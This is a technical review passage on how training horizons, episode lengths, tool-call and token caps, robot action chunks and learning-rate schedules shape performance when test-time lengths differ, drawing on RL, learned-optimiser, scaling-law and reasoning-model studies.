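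One test used a map of four rooms joined by hallways. Policies trained with a short T reached their peak spread sooner, while those trained with a longer T reached a higher peak later. The policy trained with T = 200 did poorly when h was much larger than 200. Crossing a single room takes dozens of steps, so 200 steps are too few to cover four rooms evenly. The policy had learned to concentrate on the places that were easy to reach, and it kept doing so when it had more time.

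In the other test, a simulated humanoid moved over open ground, and policies trained for short runs continued to explore well in longer ones. Mutti and colleagues attribute this to the absence of obstacles, because without them the way to cover ground in a short run is also a good way to begin a long one. The explanation is plausible, but this test differed from the one in the four rooms in much more than the lack of walls. Testing the four-rooms agent with the walls removed would have isolated their effect.

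*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several learning methods on a simulated four-legged robot and found that both the algorithm and the network design affected how well a policy performed over longer horizons than it had trained on. Good transfer to longer horizons in settings this complex remains an open problem.

Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, report a case in which the training length made almost no difference. They simulated a bricklayer's career as 49 yearly steps, from age 16 to 65. In this experiment, the policy chose only how hard to work. Hard work earns more immediately but wears down the knee. The knee's condition starts at 1, and the wear accelerates after it falls below 0.6. They trained ten policies at each of four lengths (13, 20, 30 and 49 steps) and tested all of them on the full career.

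At every length, 6 to 8 of the 10 policies behaved alike. They set effort to its maximum in the first year, then reduced it steadily, and finished with a knee condition of 0.523. The best plan keeps effort low from the start and finishes at 0.794. Maass and Janzen computed this plan by working backwards from the last year.

The mismatch did not make the policies worse because the matched policies were just as bad. In the first year the knee is undamaged, so extra effort raises the reward and does no harm yet. In the 49-step runs that Maass and Janzen examined, the policies that followed this pattern settled on full effort at the start of the career within the first 1% of training. Whole-career episodes included the later harm, but training had already settled on a poor policy. A random policy also has no generalisation gap, so a small difference between conditions is little evidence that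 a policy is good.

The agreement calls for some caution. The figure of 0.523 covers only the policies that followed the common pattern. Maass and Janzen identify that pattern by the shape of the effort schedule, so part of the similarity comes from the selection. Two of the ten policies trained on 49 steps ended at 0.64 and 0.825 instead. Early commitment also explains why the policies start alike better than it explains why a policy trained on 13 steps eventually eases off on the same schedule as one trained on 49. In a second simulation, of a 20-season basketball career, the common pattern ended at 0.614 or 0.615 for training lengths of 7, 10 and 20 seasons, but at 0.648 for 15.

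Low scores can hide a mismatch in another way. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark based on cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule), trained agents with a horizon of 32 steps and tested them at 64. The text reports drops of 10–20%, but the results table shows drops of that size only under rules absent from training. Under familiar rules, PPO's success rate fell from 7.0% to 6.7%, none of the seven agents lost more than 0.4 percentage points, and no agent overtook another. These success rates had little room to fall, since none exceeded 8.2% at either length.

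### When the end of an episode reveals the reward

So far the agents have received their rewards directly. In imitation learning and reward learning, the algorithm has to infer its goal from an expert's demonstrations or from human feedback. Researchers often test such methods by hiding an environment's known reward from the algorithm and measuring how much of it the resulting policy earns. If episodes vary in length, their endings can reveal the hidden reward.

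CartPole, a standard test problem, requires the agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Suppose an algorithm has learned nothing about poles and assigns a reward of +1 to every step. The total reward is then the number of steps the pole stays up, so maximising it teaches the agent to balance the pole. With −1 per step, the agent would learn to drop the pole as soon as possible. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so it is instead a reward of −1 per step that teaches the agent the task, which is to reach the top as soon as possible.

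The documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, therefore describes such environments as solvable by "learning a single bit: the sign of the reward." Some algorithms favour one sign by design. GAIL, for example, trains a policy to behave so that a second network cannot tell it from an expert. In an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues (2021), cited in the documentation, GAIL reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. A method can thus beat a better one on a test that suits its built-in sign and lose to it on another test. Kostrikov and colleagues also proposed a correction for the bias, but the correction only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally.

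A fixed episode length removes the leak. If every CartPole episode lasts 200 steps, whether or not the pole has fallen, a constant reward adds up to the same total whatever the agent does, so the algorithm has to learn that an upright pole is better. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used fixed lengths for this reason in their work on learning from human feedback. The documentation for the imitation library recommends fixed-length environments for all such tests, and by default the library stops with an error if someone trains GAIL or two similar methods with variable lengths. It doesn't check this for methods that copy individual actions, since these do not use episode endings. According to its documentation, variable lengths may also be acceptable when the ending reveals little about the task, as when an episode ends if a robot solving a Rubik's cube falls over.

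The recommendation is sound for comparing how well algorithms learn a goal, but a fixed episode length is not a good model of use. A real robot that falls may well stay down, and a fixed limit in training brings back the problem of the final leap.

### Caps on tool calls

Recent experiments with language models have varied the training and test limits separately. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve competition mathematics problems using a Python interpreter. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions, one limited to 10 interpreter calls per problem and the other to 50, and tested both with limits from 2 to 256 calls.

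With only 2 calls, the version trained with 10 calls solved 51.5% of the problems, while the version trained with 50 solved 32.3%. With 256 calls, they solved 77.7% and 83.0%, respectively. If a share p of problems gets 2 calls and the rest get 256, the version trained with 10 does better on average when 19.2p > 5.3(1 − p), or when p is above about 22%. A test that only used ample calls could therefore easily mislead a buyer.

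*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) found a milder version of this effect. It trained models with 2, 4 or 8 rounds of code execution and tested them with 1 to 16. On two sets of hard competition problems, the model trained with 8 rounds led the one trained with 2 by more than ten percentage points when both had 16, but it could be slightly worse when both had one. A separate comparison, averaged over seven sets of problems, shows no reversal:

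| Model size (parameters) | Trained with 2, tested with 2 | Trained with 4, tested with 2 | Trained with 2, tested with 4 | Trained with 4, tested with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 29.6% | 31.3% | 29.1% | 32.1% |
| 32 billion | 34.2% | 39.3% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

The models trained with 4 rounds did better even when the test allowed only 2, so matching the training limit to the test limit is not always best. But the mismatch here is small, and a cap of 2 rarely mattered because over 90% of the correct answers that used code involved running it only once. The differences are also uncertain because several of the sets contain few problems.

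Training everything with a very generous limit also has drawbacks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents with a fixed limit of 30 steps wasted many steps early in training and ended up worse than agents with a shorter limit. The paper proposes adjusting the limit during training instead. Reasoning models can also be trained with many token budgets, which is another way to avoid committing to one.

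### Robots that execute actions in chunks

Many robot policies that imitate human demonstrations predict a chunk of future actions at once. The robot carries out some of them, takes a new camera image and predicts again. Training fixes the prediction horizon, which is the number of actions in each chunk. The operator can change the execution horizon, which is the number of actions the robot carries out before taking a new image, without retraining. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) varied the two separately because a longer prediction horizon requires the policy to predict further ahead, while a longer execution horizon makes the robot move for longer without new information.

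Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, trained policies with several prediction horizons and tested each at several execution horizons on six simulated two-armed tasks. The success rates were:

| Actions executed per look | Trained to predict 10 | Trained to predict 20 | Trained to predict 30 | Trained to predict 40 | Trained to predict 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.2% | 68.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% |
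| 20 | – | 68.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| 30 | – | – | 70.2% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| 40 | – | – | – | 70.1% | 73.4% |

The matched policy is the worst in every row. When the robot executes 10 actions at a time, a policy trained to predict 50 beats one trained to predict 10 by 20.7 points, even though the robot discards 40 of its 50 predictions. Nie and colleagues suggest that predicting a longer stretch of an expert's movement also improves the first few actions. When the robot executed 5 actions at a time, the advantage disappeared, and most of the policies trained on longer chunks did as well as the matched one or up to 4.7 points worse. Each setting had 300 attempts per task from a single set of random seeds, so the small differences are less reliable. On one of the six tasks, the ranking of two ways of executing the same policy reversed when Nie and colleagues went from 300 attempts to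 900.

The execution horizon, the number of actions a policy takes between observations, greatly affects success even when the policy stays the same. Over 50 simulated tasks, policies trained to predict 50 actions succeeded 48.8% of the time when they took 5 actions between observations, 57.8% with 25 and 53.4% with all 50. The effect differed between tasks. Success at ringing a bell fell from 97.8% with 5 actions to 41.4% with 50, while success at handing a block from one arm to the other rose from 3.6% to 52.6%.

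*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) plots success against execution horizon, calls the result the "success-horizon curve", and notes that it often peaks in the middle. With a long horizon, the policy looks less often and so responds later to anything unexpected. A common explanation for poor results at short horizons is that each new prediction is another chance for errors to build up. But the best robot policies from reinforcement learning replan as fast as they can, so the peak may reflect a weakness of imitation learning rather than a property of the tasks.

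Nie and colleagues' method chooses the execution horizon separately for each chunk, stopping where the predicted movement slows down, since a robot tends to slow down as it grasps or releases something. It raised average success over the 50 tasks to 64.2% without retraining. On a physical arm that placed objects on a plate, it succeeded 88% of the time, but a fixed horizon of 5 actions did almost as well at 87%, ahead of 82% for 25 actions and 72% for 50. On average over the simulated tasks, 25 was the best of these three fixed horizons and 5 the worst, so someone choosing by that average would have picked 25 and ruled out 5.

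## Experiments with optimisers tuned to a fixed training length

An optimiser, the procedure that trains a neural network, is also a policy. At each step it receives information about the network's errors and chooses how to change the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. A full training run can take hundreds of thousands of steps, so researchers often tune or train optimisers on much shorter runs.

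The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, so lower is better. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, steps the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − α × gradient.

The number α is the learning rate, or step size. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from a small random batch of training examples. Adam, a widely used alternative, also scales the step for each parameter using averages of past gradients. People designed both rules by hand, and users still have to choose a learning rate.

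A learned optimiser replaces the hand-written rule with a small neural network that has parameters θ of its own. Researchers call the search for good values of θ meta-training. The optimiser trains a practice network for N steps, an outer procedure scores the result and adjusts θ, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. If ℓ_t is the practice network's loss after t steps, the two usual objectives, as Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) describe them in *VeLO*, are the average loss and the final loss:

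L_average(θ) = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_N) / N

L_final(θ) = ℓ_N

Minimising the average loss prepares the optimiser for a run that is equally likely to stop at any step up to N, while minimising the final loss prepares it for a run that always stops at N. Neither formula includes any loss after step N, so meta-training does not reward leaving the network in a good position to improve later. N has to be small because every adjustment of θ requires at least one practice run.

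### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that tuning on short runs produces learning rates that are far too small for long ones. They first studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly, the noisy quadratic. The loss is

½ × the sum over i of h_i (x_i − c_i)².

Here x_i is a parameter, h_i is the curvature (how steeply the loss rises as x_i moves away from its target), and c_i is a target that varies randomly around 0 from step to step, with variance σ_i². This variation simulates the noise from random batches.

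A greedy optimiser picks the learning rate that makes the expected loss as low as possible after the very next step, which amounts to N = 1. For plain gradient descent that rate is

α = Σ h_i² E[x_i²] / Σ h_i³ (E[x_i²] + σ_i²).

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a single parameter, the greedy choice is optimal for a run of any length. This no longer holds when parameters with different curvatures share one learning rate.

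Suppose there is a steep parameter with h = 1 and σ² = 1 and a shallow one with h = 0.01 and no noise, and that each contributes 0.5 to the loss at the start. One optimiser uses the greedy rate throughout. A patient one keeps α at 1 for 300 steps and then lowers it to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to 1/101 at step 400. Leaving out the constant amount that noise adds to every loss, the expected losses are:

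| Stop at step | Greedy | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.41 | 0.006 |

At a learning rate of 1, the steep parameter jumps to the latest random target at every step, so its share of the loss stays at 0.5, while the shallow parameter moves 1% closer to its target. The greedy optimiser soon lowers its rate to about 0.02. This immediately reduces the steep parameter's fluctuations, but the shallow parameter then moves only 0.02% closer per step. The patient optimiser has the higher loss if training stops anywhere up to step 300, so anyone comparing the two on runs that short would choose the wrong one for a run of 400 steps.

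Wu and colleagues' own version had 1,000 parameters and ran for 250 steps. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, and finished with a loss of 4.25. The greedy schedule finished at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from a single well-chosen fixed setting. Without the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one, so the bias needs both noise and unequal curvature, which are usually both present when training a neural network.

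They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The learning rate followed the formula α_t = α_0 / (1 + t/5000)^β, and they tuned α_0 and β for the lowest loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best β for 100 steps was more than a hundred times the best β for 20,000, so the learning rate decayed much faster. Schedules tuned for fewer steps generally did better at first, but those tuned for more steps later overtook them. At 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 had a training loss more than a thousand times as high as the one tuned for 20,000. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still clearly undertrained. This is unusually clean evidence about the effect of the training length used for tuning, because the network, the data and the form of the schedule all stayed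 the same.

In another experiment, the learning rate adapted during training to minimise the loss five steps ahead. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it soon shrank to almost nothing, and training was far slower than with a fixed rate chosen by hand. Using a single batch for all five steps, to remove noise from the lookahead, instead made the rates so large that training was unstable.

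These experiments tuned only the learning rate and momentum, a setting that carries part of each step into the next. Wu and colleagues argued that a fully learned optimiser could have the same problem, since its update rule can contain a schedule even without an explicit learning rate.

### VeLO beyond its practice length

Metz and colleagues at Google built VeLO, a learned optimiser of that kind. They meta-trained it on a wide variety of small tasks to reach the lowest final loss, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks). VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, without any tuning of its own.

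VeLO takes the fraction of training completed as an input, so the user has to state the length of the run at the start. In runs set to different lengths between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end of each. Partway through a run the loss can level off or rise, so measurements taken partway through a long run understate how well VeLO does in shorter ones.

For most of meta-training, training runs lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps. Metz and colleagues tested an optimiser from this stage on five tasks for up to 100,000 steps. It worked well on some tasks, but on others the loss went up and down and training looked unstable. The tasks involved small image and language models like those used in meta-training, which suggests that the longer runs caused the problem.

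They tried two repairs. The first was to add up the gradients from ten steps before each update, so that a run of 100,000 steps contained only 10,000 updates and fell within the range of lengths used in meta-training. Training became more stable and reached lower losses. But adding up gradients also averages out some of their noise, so the smaller number of updates may not fully explain the improvement. The second repair was more meta-training, on runs of up to 200,000 steps. This removed the instability on one task and greatly improved the results on two others, but it took a lot of computation.

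On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO achieved more in 46,000 steps than tuned Adam did in 184,000, and it was far more effective than Adam in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 or more, it did worse than Adam, and its results also got worse in absolute terms. Runs of 200,000 steps were still within the practice range, at its upper edge. But Metz and colleagues drew practice lengths from a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to each doubling of length. Between 200 and 200,000 steps, only about 4% of runs drawn this way are longer than 150,000.

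Users also extend runs that have already finished. Metz and colleagues compared four ways to do this on 620 tasks, splitting 20,000 steps between two runs. Simply continuing past the stated end was the worst method in 52% of cases. Keeping VeLO's internal state and raising the stated length to the new total was the best in 49%. A single run with the right length from the start beat that method in only 54% of cases, so the late correction recovered much of the loss, judged by how often each method won.

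### ELO: practising on the later steps

Longer practice runs take more compute and can destabilise meta-training. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) proposed ELO, a way to cover the later steps with less compute, in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. Their strongest version builds on an optimiser that Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) introduced in *Celo2*.

Celo2 leaves the learning-rate schedule to the user and learns only the rest of the update rule. An earlier version, Celo, also learned the schedule and did not generalise to large tasks. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this failure to the learned schedule. This fits short-horizon bias, since the schedule depends more directly on the length of the run than any other part of an optimiser.

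ELO changes the way an optimiser practises. Its objective is still the sum of the losses over a practice run, whose base length varies between 100 and 2,000 steps. If every run starts from a new random network, the optimiser gets a great deal of practice at the opening steps and none beyond step 2,000. Huang and colleagues therefore added a resume buffer:

1. After each practice run, the program finds the step at which the loss was lowest and saves the complete state of training at that point.
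2. The next run starts from the saved state with probability 0.8 and from a new random network otherwise.
3. The best state from that run replaces the one in the buffer.

On average, a chain has five practice runs before a fresh start. Since the base length averages about 1,050 steps, a typical chain covers a few thousand steps, and some go much further. The latest step reached during practice was 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with 0.9.

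Used alone, the buffer made meta-training unstable, because an optimiser that had not yet learned reliable updates kept starting from difficult states. Huang and colleagues added guidance from an expert, a hand-designed optimiser such as AdamW (a version of Adam) or Muon (a newer method for the matrices of parameters inside a network). At the start, the practice network follows the expert's updates, and the learned optimiser is scored only on how well it imitates them. Matching the direction of each update has a weight of 0.7 in this score, and matching its size has a weight of 0.3. During meta-training, the learned optimiser gradually takes over the updates, and the score gradually shifts from imitation to the practice network's loss. By the end, the learned optimiser makes every update and only the loss counts, so it can improve on the expert.

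Huang and colleagues trained the optimisers on only four tiny tasks, which involved classifying 8 × 8 pixel images from four datasets with a one-layer network 32 units wide. This took less than seven hours on one GPU. They then used the optimisers to train much larger networks, including a vision transformer trained for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The transformer reached an accuracy of 32.1% with a simple learned optimiser and 75.2% with the same kind of optimiser with ELO. It reached 74.0% with AdamW and 76.4% with ELO applied to Celo2. Lengthening the runs on the tiny tasks to as many as 10,000 steps and mixing in some imitation brought the simple optimiser only to 67.7%.

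ELO-Celo2 had the lowest loss on GPT-2 language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, ahead of well-tuned AdamW and Muon. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it still clearly improved on plain Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss.

Huang and colleagues used the simple optimiser and the smaller GPT-2 to measure what each part of ELO contributed. Expert guidance alone improved the results substantially. Adding the buffer improved them further, and its advantage grew in the later steps, where practice on those steps ought to help.

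The best resume probability depended on the test. When the optimisers trained a small image classifier for 10,000 steps, a probability of 0.1 gave the lowest loss. On the larger GPT-2, trained for about 19,000 steps, higher values did better, so Huang and colleagues picked 0.8. Tuning only on the image classifier would have led to a worse setting for the language model. Because they used the larger GPT-2 to pick 0.8, they tuned ELO partly on one of the two GPT-2 models where it beat Muon, which makes that win a little less impressive.

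### Longer runs or unfamiliar tasks

Most tests of learned optimisers change the task along with the training length. Celo2's run on ImageNet was 25 times as long as its longest practice run, on a task 30,000 times as large. It reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, but if it had failed, nobody could have told whether the length or the task was responsible.

ELO's language results partly separate the effect of training length from that of model size. The runs for the three models took 18,311, 19,074 and 19,274 steps, so length can hardly explain why Muon overtook ELO-Celo2 on the largest. Size is the most likely explanation, since that model had about ten times as many parameters as the next largest. But it also trained on fewer words per parameter and in larger batches, which could also explain the result. Huang and colleagues report that their optimisers adapt less well to changes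 in model size than good hand-designed ones do.

VeLO has similar weaknesses. It did worse than Adam on a vision model with 650 million parameters, and on an 8-billion-parameter language model it was unstable and did worse than another, untuned hand-designed optimiser. VeLO was not trained on reinforcement learning tasks, and when Metz and colleagues used it to train a simulated four-legged robot, the robot earned considerably less reward than with Adam. With one training method, the robot learned only to stand still. Training VeLO on longer runs of small image and language tasks would probably not have prevented these failures. The crystal network was also unlike the tasks VeLO was trained on, but in that experiment the task stayed the same while the length varied, so the decline at 200,000 steps does reflect length.

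### Learning-rate schedules

Most people who train networks use a hand-designed optimiser with a learning-rate schedule, and here it is easy to vary the length alone. The most common schedule for language models has been the cosine. After a short warm-up, during which the rate rises to its peak, the rate at step t is

α_t = α_min + ½ (α_max − α_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)).

The cycle length T is the step at which the learning rate reaches its minimum, usually a tenth of the peak. A schedule with T = 100,000 is a policy tuned for runs of 100,000 steps. If the run stops at step 80,000, the rate is still 19% of the peak instead of 10%, and at step 50,000 it is 55%. Stopping early therefore leaves noise in the parameters that a lower rate would have removed.

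Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested learning-rate cycles 1 to 5 times as long as the training run. Results were clearly worse when the cycle was more than 25% longer than the run. A cycle that is too short also does harm. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) uses a formula fitted to training curves to explain that the learning rate then falls early, so the network's weights move less before they settle. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) calculates the same optimum for a simpler class of problems, where an upper bound on the error is lowest when the cycle is as long as the run.

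*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) trained the same model with cosine schedules of several lengths, keeping the data and the rest of the optimiser identical. At each step count compared, the schedule made for that length scored best, so the ranking of the schedules changes with the stopping point.

Even the shape of a learning rate schedule can reflect the runs it was developed for. *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements* (2023) tested the hypothesis that the cosine schedule suits long runs in computer vision by trying it on shorter ones. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than linear decay when training lasted fewer than 30 passes through the data. For language models with a known training budget, *Straight to Zero* (2025) compared hundreds of runs, using models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that linear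 decay to zero worked best at the usual ratio of data to model size.

Someone who does not know the training length in advance can keep the learning rate constant and lower it only in a final cooldown. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched a well-tuned cosine schedule almost exactly. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 was nearly enough. The user can start the cooldown at any time, or go back to a checkpoint from before it and train for longer. But the user still has to know that training is about to end early enough to run the cooldown. If a machine fails or the money runs out before then, the user is left with a network trained only at the full rate, which has a much higher loss.

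Weight averaging doesn't require knowing in advance when training will end. It keeps an average of the network's parameters over recent steps, which cancels some of the noise without lowering the learning rate. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* found that averaging helped a great deal at every stage of training but did not quite match a cooldown. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) found a more favourable result with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, trained on up to 32 times the usual amount of data. Averaging with a constant or slowly falling learning rate gave losses comparable to those of a well-tuned cosine schedule throughout. Models of this size therefore seem to lose little when training is not tuned to a fixed length, though the two papers differ on whether they lose anything.

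### How far schedules distorted the early scaling laws

The match between schedule and run length became part of a dispute about the best size for a language model. A scaling law relates the best model size N to the amount of computing C, in the form N ∝ C^a. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a was 0.73 after adjustments, or 0.88 without them. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5, and concluded that most large models were too big for the amount of data they had been trained on. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much data as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better with the same amount of computing.

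Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule, which ended at about 130 billion tokens, and had estimated the losses of shorter runs from intermediate points in it. These estimates were too high because the learning rate had not yet come down, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing the earlier law and correcting one thing at a time. The table gives their results on one of two datasets.

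| Set-up | Exponent a | Growth of the best model size for 10 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Also counting the cost of the last layer | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Also matching the cosine decay to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Constant rate after warm-up, with other settings tuned to model size | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

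Matching the decay to the run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row reaches Hoffmann and colleagues' value with no decay. Matched decay did lower the loss substantially for both small and large budgets, but it had little effect on which model size came out best. Porian and colleagues conclude that the explanation was wrong.

The learning-rate schedule includes a warm-up as well as a decay, and Kaplan and colleagues had set the warm-up's length to suit very long runs. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, and for small models the best stopping point came before it ended or soon after. These models had to train for longer than they otherwise should have to get past the warm-up. Correcting the warm-up length moved the exponent by 0.10, three times as much as correcting the decay, because a warm-up of fixed length penalises small models much more than large ones.

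## Experiments with reasoning models cut off at a token limit

Training also fixes the length of a run in advance for reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps, often using thousands of tokens, before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Each attempt has a token cap, and an attempt that reaches it without an answer usually counts as wrong.

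People who use the model may set a different token limit from the one used in training, to save time or money. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) calls the training limit H_train and the limit in use H_test. Training maximises the expected reward of reasoning that is at most H_train tokens long, but the user gets the score the model reaches at H_test.

Testers also differ in how they handle a run that reaches the cap. Some mark it wrong, while others end the reasoning and make the model answer from what it has written so far. The choice greatly affects scores at small caps, because a model forced to answer a multiple-choice question has some chance of being right even if its reasoning was stopped after one token.

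### Rankings that change with the cap

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four open models with seven caps between 64 and 4,096 tokens and marked unfinished runs as wrong. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each). The clearest changes in rank were between LLaMA-3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model that they asked to work step by step, and GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller reasoning model:

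| Questions | Cap in tokens | LLaMA-3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 62.4% | 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | 77.6% | 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | 512 | 49.4% | 30.0% |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | 63.3% | 48.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | 50.0% | 51.0% |

The reversal on GSM8K is well supported, since both leads are far larger than chance would produce on 1,319 questions. LLaMA's accuracy barely changes after 512 tokens, while GPT-OSS keeps improving. If a share p of users stop at 256 tokens and the rest at 4,096, LLaMA is the better choice when 13.8p > 17.3(1 − p), or when p is above about 56%. On the other two sets, LLaMA's leads at 1,024 tokens are statistically significant but GPT-OSS's leads at 4,096 are not, so the evidence supports the claim that LLaMA loses a large lead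 but not that GPT-OSS overtakes it.

Some of the changes at the top of the ranking come from scoring unfinished runs as wrong. On GPQA Diamond with a 512-token limit, the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, ranked first with 21.2%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. It led because more of the other models' runs were unfinished.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore repeated the comparison on questions that all four models had finished. GPT-OSS still led on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at 4,096 tokens, but Qwen-3 32B, a reasoning model that often ran out of tokens, overtook it on MATH-500. They conclude that the reversals still hold. But showing a reversal requires results at two caps, and they report controlled results for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond only at 4,096 tokens. At small caps, all four models finished too few of the same questions for the comparison. The experiment shows that the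 cap changes which model is most useful, but not whether one model reasons better in its first few hundred tokens.

They also found 1,193 cases in which a model was right under a smaller cap and wrong under a larger one, even though it finished on its own both times. They interpret these as overthinking, in which extra reasoning spoils a correct answer, but this is probably a mistake. The prompt did not mention the cap, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so a run that ended within the smaller cap should be the same under a larger one. Differences in how the hosting services ran the models are a more likely cause. LLaMA-3 8B accounts for 712 of the cases, and it ran on three different services.

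### Reasoning better or finishing sooner

Suppose one model scores 60% at 512 tokens and another scores 45%. The first model may have better early reasoning, or it may have finished more of the questions. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated these explanations by stopping two runs on the same question at the same length, which they call a matched horizon, and recording whether each run had already finished.

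The experiments used gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI that have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The models learned these settings in training, and none specifies a length. The test questions were the GPQA Diamond set and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question. Each model answered each question three times at every setting.

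The main comparison has four steps:

1. The model answers a question at low or medium effort, and its reasoning ends by itself after L tokens.
2. The model answers the same question at high effort, and the researchers keep only the first L tokens of that reasoning.
3. They close both pieces of reasoning in the same way and put both under the same medium-effort instruction.
4. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters and take the most probable letter as its answer.

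If the high-effort run finishes before L tokens, the method uses all of its reasoning. It also produces an answer for an unfinished run, and that answer depends on the reasoning. In a check on gpt-oss-20b, replacing the reasoning with reasoning from a different question lowered accuracy by 18.1 points.

Across two models, two sets of questions and two lower settings, the lower setting did better in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. When the researchers let the model write its answer, instead of reading the answer from its probabilities, the lead was 15.5 to 25.9 points.

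These leads were measured at the point where the lower-effort run stopped. By then it had reached an answer, while the high-effort run was usually still working, so the leads don't show that lower effort produces better reasoning per token. Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared the runs at a fixed 512 tokens. The lower settings still led in every case, but by only 2.8 to 19.0 points.

The lead at 512 tokens is a sum over groups of paired runs:

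lead = the sum over groups of (share of pairs in the group × lead within the group).

If only the lower-effort run has finished in 40% of pairs, for example, and it leads by 30 points there, that group contributes 12 points. The actual contributions across the eight comparisons were:

| State of the two runs at 512 tokens | Contribution to the lower setting's lead |
|---|---|
| Only the lower-effort run has finished | +3.4 to +15.8 points |
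| Neither has finished | −1.0 to +3.2 points |
| Both have finished | −1.5 to +0.1 points |

Pairs in which only the high-effort run had finished make up the remainder. The top row shows the largest positive contribution in all eight comparisons. Where neither run had finished, there was no statistically clear difference between the settings. Most of the lead therefore comes from finishing sooner.

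Finishing sooner still helps someone with a 512-token limit. The high-effort run also had to give an answer at the limit, so a missing answer cannot explain the gap. By then, only the lower-effort run had reached a conclusion in its text. The decomposition doesn't show whether that run reasoned more directly or just committed to an answer with less checking.

High effort can be more accurate than the lower settings when every run is allowed to finish, but low or medium effort does better when runs are cut off at 512 tokens. A test under either condition gives the correct result for users whose token limit it matches.

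Confidence changes as well as accuracy. When a lower-effort run ended on a wrong answer, the model often gave that answer an extremely high probability. In 20.9% to 36.0% of completed lower-effort runs, it gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the high-effort runs stopped at the same length. If the stopping rule is a confidence threshold, a confidently wrong run will pass it.

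At much larger caps, too, accuracy can rise because more outputs finish. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) raised the cap for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens on tasks that put many items into one prompt. In the main setting, overall accuracy rose because far fewer outputs were invalid, while accuracy on the valid outputs stayed about the same. This is weaker evidence than paired runs would give, because the valid outputs under the two caps may cover different tasks. In a second group of tests, invalid outputs again became rare, but accuracy did not consistently improve.

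### Asking for a quicker answer

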